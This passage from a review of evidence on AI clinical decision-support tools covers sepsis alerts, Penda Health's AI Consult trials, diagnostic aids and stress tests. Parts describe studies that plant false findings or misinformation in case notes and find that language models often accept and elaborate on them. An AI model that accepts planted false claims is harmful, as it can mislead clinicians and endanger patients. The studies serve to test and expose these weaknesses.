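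The language model collects the evidence, and a transparent formula makes the diagnosis. In the earlier records used for validation, this combined system caught 72.1% of sepsis cases, while asking Mixtral directly whether the patient had sepsis caught 34.4%. Mixtral is now an old model, so a current one might do better on the direct question. The formula shares a weakness with INTERNIST-I because it treats related signs as independent evidence. For example, raised lactate and acidic blood often occur together, but the formula can count both.

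From 1 May to 15 June 2024, the system ran on live records in two emergency departments. Of the 754 patient visits in the analysis, 139 involved sepsis. COMPOSER alone had a sensitivity of 70.8% and a positive predictive value of 25.1%. Adding the notes left sensitivity unchanged and raised the positive predictive value to 58.2%. At these rates, both versions caught about 98 of the 139 sepsis visits, but false alerts fell from about 290 to about 70.

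This is the clearest measurement of what text adds to a hospital tool, but the scoring favored the tool. The team counted an alert as correct if severe sepsis appeared anywhere in the top five for a patient with sepsis, but counted a false alert only if it ranked first for a patient without sepsis. The team could therefore have missed some false alerts. If the true number of false alerts was twice the published one, the positive predictive value would be about 41%, which is still much better than 25.1%.

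The analysis also left out every patient whose risk score never passed 0.5. This does not affect the positive predictive value, because those patients could not set off an alert. But the tool missed any of them who had sepsis, so its true sensitivity was probably lower than 70.8%.

Two physicians on the research team reviewed 50 of the false alerts and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Shashikumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the alerts would have been useful anyway. But if the treating doctors had already written that they suspected an infection, they would have learned little from the alert. They might still have acted sooner because of it, since none of the patients had yet received antibiotics.

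The system ran silently, calculating alerts but showing them to nobody. The study therefore did not test whether nurses would have responded or whether patients would have benefited. The team had earlier linked COMPOSER without the text reader to a 17% relative fall in deaths from sepsis, but that result can't be assumed to hold for the new version. Fewer false alerts ought to reduce alert fatigue, but testing this would require a study in which staff can see the alerts.

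### Why narrow tools have more to show

These narrow tools have been studied in thousands of patients, and researchers have reported deaths or readmissions as outcomes for two of them. ISABEL's hospital study covered 104 cases and relied on a panel's opinion of them. This difference in evidence comes partly from what researchers can count, so it does not by itself show that narrow tools work better.

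A pneumonia tool is easier to evaluate because it covers one disease with one set of guidelines and an obvious outcome, and hospital databases already record the diagnosis, the antibiotic and whether the patient died. The 77 ISABEL patients with a known discharge diagnosis had about 50 different conditions, from constipation to stroke. No single treatment or test result could show whether the advice had helped, so senior doctors had to read the records and judge each case.

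A general aid also changes the outcome for few patients, which makes its effect hard to detect. Suppose that all 595 attempts to use ISABEL had worked, and that it had supplied the correct diagnosis as often as it did in the 104 cases. About one in 400 of all the eligible children would then have had a correct diagnosis added. Suppose also that 5% of children normally have some bad outcome, such as an emergency return to hospital, and that each added diagnosis prevents one. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

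patients per group = 16 × rate × (1 − rate) / (difference in rates)²

A trial would need almost 250,000 children in total to detect a difference of 0.25 percentage points when the rate is 5%. Dean and colleagues estimated that about 9,370 patients would be enough to detect a two-percentage-point fall in deaths from pneumonia.

Ease of measurement is only part of the explanation. The Wisconsin screener and COMPOSER run automatically, even when a doctor has no doubts, and the screener's alert includes an order that a clinician can place immediately. A doctor who reads ten possible diagnoses still has to choose one, decide on a test and order it. This may be why ISABEL improved doctors' lists of diagnoses more than their plans.

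Prompts tied to an action can also change practice without making a diagnosis. A trial that physicians commented on in ACP JournalWise randomly assigned hospitals to receive either an antibiotic prompt for patients with pneumonia, along with coaching and feedback, or educational material alone. Hospitals with the prompt prescribed fewer broad-spectrum antibiotics, with no difference in length of stay or admissions to intensive care. Because it was randomized, the trial is better evidence of cause than Dean's rollout, but it concerns a treatment decision made after doctors had already diagnosed the patient.

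Narrow diagnostic tools also have a smaller advantage than one would expect from the number of patients. Dean's trial provides little evidence about diagnosis, the Wisconsin alert led to few consultations, and no clinician saw COMPOSER-LLM's alerts. *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management*, a review from September 2026, found that the evidence for AI-assisted screening was strongest in opioid use disorder, but that real-world use of such tools was still limited to a few applications in well-resourced institutions.

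Researchers could make general aids easier to test by randomising patients at the moment a doctor asks for help. Under the same assumptions as before, the trial would need only about 1,800 patients, because it would leave out the many whose doctors did not ask for help. If only one added diagnosis in five prevented a bad outcome, it would need about 45,000. One hospital could not recruit that many quickly, but a large hospital group with a shared records system could attempt it.

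## Trials and large comparisons with patients in clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, which handle about 400,000 visits a year. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training. Clinical officers diagnose and prescribe independently, and often have no senior doctor to ask. Since 2024, Penda's officers have had access to AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to comment on their notes. Researchers have twice compared officers with and without the tool, and the second time they followed patients for two weeks. This is the fullest test so far of a language model used to advise clinicians on real patients.

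### How AI Consult checks a record

Officers had to press a button to use the first version, and they often did not. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025 and runs automatically.

Penda's electronic record has separate fields for the complaint, the clinical notes, tests, the diagnosis and medicines. When an officer moves from one field to another after typing, the software sends GPT-4o everything in the record so far, except details that identify the patient. The software also sends instructions that cover local diseases, Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own procedures, with examples of minor and serious problems. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average.

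Green puts a tick on the screen. Yellow, for moderate concerns, shows a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then change the entry, which triggers a new check, or leave it alone.

Penda at first ran the check when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Early versions also raised red alerts for so many gaps in the patient's history that Penda relaxed the threshold. Missing vital signs still trigger a red alert, so some red alerts concern an incomplete record rather than a wrong diagnosis.

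OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an officer who diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood count also showed anaemia with very small red cells. The alert flagged the anaemia and suggested tests to find its cause. The officer added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses but left the list of tests unchanged, so the final record gives a cause that the suggested tests had not confirmed. A reviewer would probably rate this record higher than the original. The record doesn't show whether the patient took iron or felt better.

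### The 2025 comparison

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran silently and logged the alerts they would have seen. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which officers had the tool. They scored four aspects of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main analysis covers visits from 1 March onwards:

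| | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Agreement between raters (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 0.26 |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 0.22 |

(The error rates follow from the published reductions and the published number of visits needed to avoid one error.)

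The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors barely changed when Korom and colleagues adjusted for differences between officers, clinics and patients. The study's headline figure is 39,849 visits, but the groups in the paper add up to 39,579. OpenAI's announcement gives 20,859 visits with the tool and the paper gives 20,589, so somebody probably swapped two digits. The discrepancy doesn't affect the error rates, which come from the rated sample.

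By these ratings, more than half of ordinary visits involved a treatment error. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* suggests that unusually high error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the gains. A strict standard would not by itself create a difference between the groups, but it makes the absolute numbers look more impressive. For example, some of the estimated 22,000 diagnostic errors a year that the tool would avert at Penda may be trivial.

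The comparison also tested Penda's efforts to get officers to use the software well. From March, Penda coached the officers who had the tool, appointed colleagues to promote it, and told each officer how their responses to red alerts compared with their peers'. Before then, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3% (95% confidence interval −3.0 to 11.1). Penda considers the coaching essential to making the tool work, which is plausible. But the other officers got no similar attention, so part of the improvement may have come from knowing that managers were watching.

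OpenAI paid for the study, advised on the tool's development, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Seven of the 18 authors work for OpenAI, and nearly all the others work for Penda. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the notes. GPT-4.1's ratings indicated a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% from the physicians' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that this may be because officers using AI Consult were already writing notes for a language model to assess.

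Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients did not respond.

### The randomised trial

Four days after the comparison ended, a second team began enrolling patients in a trial designed to measure patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The team enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The tool used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models. The trial offered officers no extra incentives to use the tool.

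The researchers randomised officers instead of patients because an officer could not realistically switch between working with and without the tool. Neither the patients nor the research assistants who telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit knew which group the officer was in. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, and suffering harm or an error such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Two of six Kenyan family physicians independently reviewed each reported event, and a third settled any disagreement that remained after discussion.

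The analysis covered 9,347 patients after exclusions, mostly of patients who had seen more than one officer or could not be reached. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no difference. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

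Reports of the trial can therefore give opposite impressions. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw rates, which make the tool look slightly worse than no tool. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant.

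### How adjustment can reverse a result

The raw odds ratio is 1.08, slightly against the tool. Adjustment can reverse the direction if some clinics have more failures than others and the tool was used more at those clinics. Take two invented clinics:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 3 of 500 (0.6%) |
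| Both | 24 of 1,400 (1.7%) | 33 of 1,500 (2.2%) |

At each clinic, the failure rate is a quarter lower with the tool. The overall rate is higher with the tool because two thirds of the patients seen with it attended clinic A, where failures are common, compared with fewer than a third of the patients seen without it.

The real trial was uneven in the same way. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. Differences between officers can also skew the raw totals, for example if one busy officer has many patients who come back. The trial's statistical model accounts for both problems by using a different underlying failure rate for each clinic and each officer.

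The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it relies more on comparisons between officers at the same clinic. But it also depends more on the model, and the data included only 196 failures, or about two per officer. Agweyu and colleagues report that estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. Their method draws each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 results are not independent and are weaker evidence than they appear.

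The trial may have underestimated any effect of AI Consult. Most of the officers had probably used the tool before, since Penda had offered the first version from 2024, and half the officers in the 2025 comparison had just used the second version for 11 weeks. Control officers may have kept good habits learned from it. Officers with and without the tool also worked in the same clinics and could discuss patients, and a software error briefly gave some control officers access.

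### Better notes, but the same prescribing

The six family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits without knowing whether the officer had used the tool. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the note.

Measures that depended less on a reader's overall impression did not improve:

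| | Without the tool | With the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct use of antibiotics in patients with fever | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Malaria drug given without a positive test | 7 of 29 (24%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
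| Malnutrition diagnosed in children under five | 43 of 120 (36%) | 49 of 130 (38%) | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |
| Classed as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 1,578 of 2,896 (54%) | 1,447 of 2,904 (50%) | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.98) |

The results for antibiotics, malaria drugs and malnutrition come from too few patients to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. The blood pressure result is more informative because it covers more than 5,500 adults, and the upper end of its confidence interval is only a small increase in new diagnoses.

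Officers with the tool identified fewer patients at risk of diabetes. Agweyu and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4o recognised more of these patients as already having diabetes, which would take them out of the at-risk group. But the published numbers of patients diagnosed with diabetes were similar, 33 without the tool and 32 with it, though they may leave out people diagnosed before the trial. The difference in at-risk patients could also be due to chance, since the researchers tested many measures without correcting for the number of tests.

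Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost four cents, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the tool. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the trial's results. Officers prescribed antibiotics to about the same share of patients with fever, so the savings may have come from choosing cheaper ones.

### What the red alerts advised

The family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424 (about 92% combined), neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 (4.2%). Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The physicians considered the officer's response justified in only 28.4% of cases, so in their view officers often disregarded good advice.

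The 92% is not a positive predictive value, since advice to record a missing temperature can be safe and appropriate even when the diagnosis is right. The 2025 comparison better shows how well the colours identify wrong diagnoses. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits where the final check of the diagnosis was red, 35.3% where it was yellow and 20.5% where it was green. A red alert about a diagnosis therefore deserves attention, but a green tick is only weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

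Even a low rate of bad advice can affect many visits across a clinic network. By the end of the 2025 comparison, about 35% of visits to officers with the tool began with a red check at some stage. If that held for all of Penda's visits, and 4.2% of the visits with a red check involved unsafe or inappropriate advice, that would be nearly 6,000 visits a year.

An earlier study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), looked at whether officers reject bad advice. It covers the first version of AI Consult, which also used GPT-4o, from July to September 2024. Officers pressed the button in 46.8% of consultations. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and judged that the advice included something potentially harmful in 115 (7.8%). In 67 of those (58%), the final record at least partly reflected the harmful advice. Officers acted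 on useful advice only 22% of the time. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

The comparison makes over-reliance look more severe than it was. A later audit of the 37 most serious cases found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the officer's notes. An officer who ignored that advice and changed nothing would still appear to have followed it, whereas useful advice counted as followed only if the officer changed something.

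### How many patients a trial needs

Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Expecting a drop that large was optimistic, because many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, and others return for reasons that checking the notes could not change.

If the true odds ratio were 0.77, the tool would reduce failures from 2.0% to about 1.55%. The rule of thumb used for ISABEL, applied to the average of these two rates, gives 16 × 0.01775 × 0.98225 / 0.0045², or nearly 14,000 patients per group. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so adding another of them provides less information than adding a patient of a different officer. The trial's planners allowed for this by multiplying the number of patients by 1.5. With the same adjustment, a new trial would need about 40,000 patients in total, more than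 four times as many as this one analysed.

Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people. He probably meant a trial measuring hospital admissions and deaths, since the trial report says that detecting modest differences in rare clinical events would take more than 100,000 patients. In the trial, 17 patients without the tool and 14 with it were admitted to hospital or died. By the same rule, detecting a similar proportional fall in these events would take about 145,000 patients in total, before allowing for patients who share an officer.

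The same rarity limits what the trial can show about safety. Reviewers judged that the tool caused none of the serious events. But if the tool seriously harmed 1 in 1,560 patients, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no cases among the trial's 4,693 patients. The trial is therefore compatible with rates of serious harm up to that level, or as many as 256 patients a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. The paper's abstract calls the tool safe, but its discussion states, more accurately, that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment, who might have had the most to gain or lose from the advice.

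A larger trial would still need an outcome that captures the benefit of a better diagnosis. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert about his fast heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If she had sent him home, he might have seemed well two weeks later and been counted as a success.

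Judging care by return visits can also make bad prescribing look good. In the 2025 comparison, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicines. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they got the medicines they felt they needed. The 2026 trial partly avoided this problem by counting inappropriate prescriptions as failures, but its panel reviewed only patients with a reported event.

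### Better care or better writing

Agweyu and colleagues argue that better notes and decisions may eventually lead to better outcomes, and the trial's results don't contradict this. In the 2025 comparison, officers with the tool made about 5.5 fewer diagnostic errors per 100 visits. If one such error in 20 leads to a treatment failure, the tool would prevent about 0.28 failures per 100 visits. Detecting that difference would take more than 36,000 patients per group, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit of this size.

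The physicians who rated the visits saw only what the officers had written. By the end of the 2025 comparison, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. In the trial, officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record. If two officers examine a child equally well but only one writes down that the child is drinking normally, a physician reading the notes will rate that officer's care higher.

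The trial's three odds ratios, for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness, are almost identical. The tool may have improved all three equally, or fuller notes may have made raters more generous about the diagnosis and treatment plan. Hiding which officers had the tool does not prevent this second effect, because raters can respond to a fuller note without knowing why it is fuller.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by having physicians examine the same patients as 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. Each health worker saw a patient, wrote a plan, read a language model's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the patient independently, and later rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The study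 covered 660 patients, but only 491 count towards these ratings because a software error put the plans in a fixed order for the rest.

The health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of cases and the prescriptions in 54%, and overwhelmingly reported that the model's feedback was helpful. Academic physicians who only read the notes also preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in the plans. The model's recommendations were about as likely to move a plan away from the examining physician's tests and prescriptions as towards them. Health workers were barely better than chance at choosing the recommendations that moved the plan closer.

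Because an examining physician can be wrong, Abaluck and colleagues also used laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia. The feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to request tests for urinary infection and anaemia that turned out negative. It did not significantly increase the number of cases they would have detected. As in Friedman's experiment, there was no comparison group that reconsidered their decisions without the program, and this omission would normally make a tool look better than it is.

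The Nigerian result shows that people who read the notes can see an improvement that people who examined the patients cannot. It doesn't prove that the Kenyan ratings were wrong, because the Nigerian health workers had different training from Penda's officers, received one round of feedback instead of alerts as they typed, and were not treating the patients. But together with the unchanged prescribing at Penda, the result makes the better ratings in Kenya weak evidence of better diagnosis. AI Consult clearly improved what officers wrote and may have improved some of what they did, so the University of Birmingham's headline, that the tool "improved clinician decisions", is too confident.

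### Trials in hospitals

Randomised evidence from hospitals is scarcer and mostly concerns other kinds of software. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, found that only 8 of 20 studies had evaluated a tool in a live or prospective setting, most of them at a single centre. They covered varied tasks, including detecting heart attacks and ordering scans, so they provide little evidence about general diagnosis.

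The most relevant hospital trial tested Isabel Pro, the commercial successor to ISABEL, with 1,204 patients at four Swiss hospitals between June 2022 and June 2023. *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality* describes the plan for the trial, and Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*. The hospitals' emergency departments alternated between periods with and without the program, in a randomly assigned order. The patients had abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness. Nurses entered each patient's basic details and main symptom, and reminded junior doctors to add their findings and read the suggestions before ordering further tests.

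The main outcome was a warning sign of poor diagnosis within 14 days, such as unplanned care or a changed diagnosis. It occurred in 18% of patients in both groups (100 of 559 with the program and 119 of 645 without it). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.3). If the rate without the program is 18%, that interval is compatible with a rate of about 14% to 23% with the program.

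Hautz and colleagues checked whether their outcome reflected diagnostic quality. Senior emergency doctors reviewed 100 records and found a missed opportunity for diagnosis in 54% of patients with a warning sign and 4% of those without one. The outcome is therefore informative, but nearly half of the warning signs had some other explanation. If the program had prevented a fifth of the missed opportunities among patients with warning signs, the overall rate would have fallen by only about two percentage points. A trial would need about 5,600 patients per group to detect that, and more after allowing for similarities between patients at the same hospital.

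Two older randomised trials that Hautz and colleagues cite also found no benefit. One, with 10,663 patients, tested software that suggested laboratory tests to Belgian general practitioners and found no difference in diagnostic errors. The other tested a general decision-support program, Problem-Knowledge Couplers, in about 1,900 outpatients and found no significant difference in quality of care.

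None of these three programs was a language model, so a current model might give better suggestions. Better suggestions might still have made little difference in the Swiss hospitals, because patients in both groups already had a second opinion. Junior doctors there discussed every case with a senior emergency doctor before the patient left the department.

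## Stress tests, incident reports and surveys of harm

The Kenyan trial could have missed a serious harm that affected one patient in 1,560, and it ended after 12 weeks, too soon to show whether officers were losing their own skills. Evidence about such harms comes mostly from weaker sources. In a stress test, researchers run a program on cases designed to expose a particular fault. They can run thousands of cases to detect rare faults, but no patient receives the advice. Incident reports concern real patients, but nobody knows what share of incidents they capture. Surveys show how many clinicians use the programs, and so how many patients a fault might affect.

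### Dangerous omissions

NOHARM, a stress test of advice to clinicians, uses questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists in 2023 and 2024. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had three physicians rate each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, across 100 cases. Ratings ran from 1 (severe harm if the doctor does it) to 9 (severe harm if the doctor doesn't). Each language model being tested then wrote a plan, and a second model compared the plan with the ratings. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed that it was.

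The 2026 version covers 20 language models and four commercial tools that use retrieval. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems, and the commercial tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases, but this is a very weak baseline because no doctor would take that approach to every case.

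These percentages don't measure how often patients were harmed, because an omission harms a patient only if the doctor also fails to think of the missing step. The grading was also strict, often counting a step as missing if the plan only implied it. Many omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might not expect a second opinion to cover.

Wu and colleagues also had 101 generalist physicians each work through six cases in April 2026, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The physicians scored higher when they could use AI, but still below many models working alone. Plans that combined the physicians' own with every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them would have scored higher than either alone, so the physicians and the model were leaving out different things. That makes the model's omissions less worrying, but it also means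 the physicians passed over a lot of good advice.

Models also left out more than they got wrong in other tests from 2026, though not when the task was diagnosis. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), omissions outnumbered errors for 29 of 30 models. During the work-up, models omitted 33.4% of the expected decisions and got 0.3% wrong. At the diagnosis stage, they omitted 11.3% and got 15.4% wrong.

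The worst omissions from a list of suggested diagnoses are "cannot-miss" diagnoses, and *Green Shielding* (2026) reports that every model it tested covered few of them. But doctors disagree about which diagnoses count as cannot-miss. Two clinicians checked the reference lists for 50 questions, and for 28 of those questions at least one clinician thought a cannot-miss diagnosis was missing. The finding that coverage is low is therefore more reliable than any exact percentage.

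### Invented findings

Models rarely seem to make up findings when they summarise a record. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) found consistently low rates of made-up findings in ten models, but their whole-patient summaries left out 45% to 62% of the relevant findings even with the best prompts.

Large language models often accept made-up details in a case. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 vignettes that each contained one made-up laboratory test, sign or disease. The six models tested elaborated on the made-up detail in 50% to 82% of answers, depending on the model and settings. A prompt designed to prevent this lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%.

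In *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 did no better by default, adopting the invented detail in 65% of runs. Adding a single instruction reduced this to 7.67%. The error rate therefore depends on how a hospital sets up the model as well as which model it buys. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with stronger models, which may behave differently.

The planted-detail tests show that models accept false details, but they don't measure how often this would mislead a clinician. A real note is unlikely to mention a test that doesn't exist. Its errors are more often real findings that somebody misread or mistyped, and neither a doctor nor a program could detect these from the text alone.

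*Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis* describes a test closer to ordinary use. Readers typed descriptions of scans into a tool from Perplexity and asked what the diagnosis might be. The tool's answers contained invented statements in 13 of 113 cases (11.5%), mostly wrong descriptions of how a disease looks on a scan. The readers had typed in inaccurate information in 9.2% of cases.

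### Errors already in the record

In a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar's team inserted false recommendations into real discharge notes, one per note. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that 20 models accepted false claims 32% of the time overall. The rate was almost 47% when the claim was in a hospital note and 9% when it came from Reddit. In an example from Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, several models accepted a note's advice that patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet drink cold milk.

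The Reddit claims were common health myths, and the models' training data may have included rebuttals of them, so the gap between notes and Reddit posts doesn't prove that models are more likely to accept claims written in doctors' prose. Results also varied widely by model. OpenAI's models were the least susceptible, while others accepted up to 63.6% of false claims.

Software can also introduce errors. Many clinicians now use language models to draft notes, and a draft may record a suspicion the doctor never had. For example, a doctor might write that a cancer is unlikely to have returned, and mention it only because the patient keeps asking. A model could turn this into a diagnosis under consideration.

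Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested whether a diagnosis that one model adds to a clinical note carries over into a second model's summary. They took 300 hospital records that predate language models and had one model add an unsupported "possible" diagnosis to a note. Google's Gemma-4-26B then summarised the hospital stay. The added diagnosis appeared in 24.6% of summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was not. Almost all the summaries that included it still called it a possibility, and the usual quality scores did not detect the problem.

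A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the cases and considered only 14 of the added diagnoses truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 carried over, and he thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. This is one person's opinion of very few cases. The experiment also couldn't show how often drafting tools add such diagnoses in practice, and without that figure nobody can estimate the harm.

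A second model is not yet a dependable way for a hospital to check its notes for errors. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested models on pairs of notes that differ by one sentence, correct in one note and wrong in the other. A model that understands the case should flag only the note with the error. Models often gave both notes the same label, and although they could find the relevant evidence, they could not judge it.

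### The same illness in a different patient

Researchers test for bias by keeping the medical facts the same and changing only the description of the patient, so any consistent change in the advice must come from the description. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes the largest such test, in which Omar's team gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled high-income, and more often advised no further testing for those labelled low-income.

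UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that AI tools were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that models recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ labels as for other groups. Prompting reduced the bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

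The same researchers tested GPT-5 and found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, while GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, by other researchers, found biases by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance in three Chinese models. One of them, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

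The wording of a case can have a similar effect to labels, so removing labels from the record would not solve the problem. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retold 1,000 examination cases in a clinical voice, a voice reflecting the patient's economic situation, and a voice reflecting the patient's culture, while keeping the facts the same. In one case, 8 of 11 models diagnosed Pick's disease, a form of dementia, from the clinical version, but 8 of 11 diagnosed dementia with Lewy bodies from the cultural version. Larger models were more accurate, but the tests did not show that wording affected them less.

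These experiments are strong evidence that the way a patient is described can change a model's advice, but weaker evidence that patients are harmed. Some descriptions may be medically relevant. For example, a doctor has good reason to ask where an unhoused patient will sleep after discharge. Doctors also have biases, and a tool would make care less fair only if its bias added to theirs.

### Why a miss and a false alarm should not count equally

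Overall accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose two programs each check 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have a dangerous illness, and each makes 20 errors. The first misses ten of the sick patients and raises ten false alarms, while the second misses one and raises 19 false alarms. Both are 98% accurate, but if a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does 20, the first program's errors do 210 units of harm and the second's do 39.

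*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), a test on emergency patients with chest pain, has a separate "dangerous-miss rate" because overall accuracy can hide missed emergencies. The rate covers five conditions, including heart attacks, clots in the lungs and tears in the aorta. One common type of heart attack accounted for 469 of 9,073 visits, so a program could miss every one of those and lose only about five percentage points of overall accuracy.

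The costs of the two errors also determine when a program should raise an alarm. If the probability of disease is *p*, staying silent costs *p* times the cost of a miss on average, and raising an alarm costs (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. An alarm is worthwhile when

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a needless alert are equally bad, the alert threshold is 50%. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or just under 5%. The Wisconsin opioid screener raised its alert at an estimated risk of 5%, which makes sense if a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless alert and the estimates are accurate.

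A language model that answers "high risk" or "low risk" also has a threshold, but nobody has chosen it. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four open models (two versions each of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1) data on 768 women and asked who was at high risk of diabetes. Without instructions about the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms, the models flagged 88% to 98% of the women with the disease, but also 51% to 72% of those without it.

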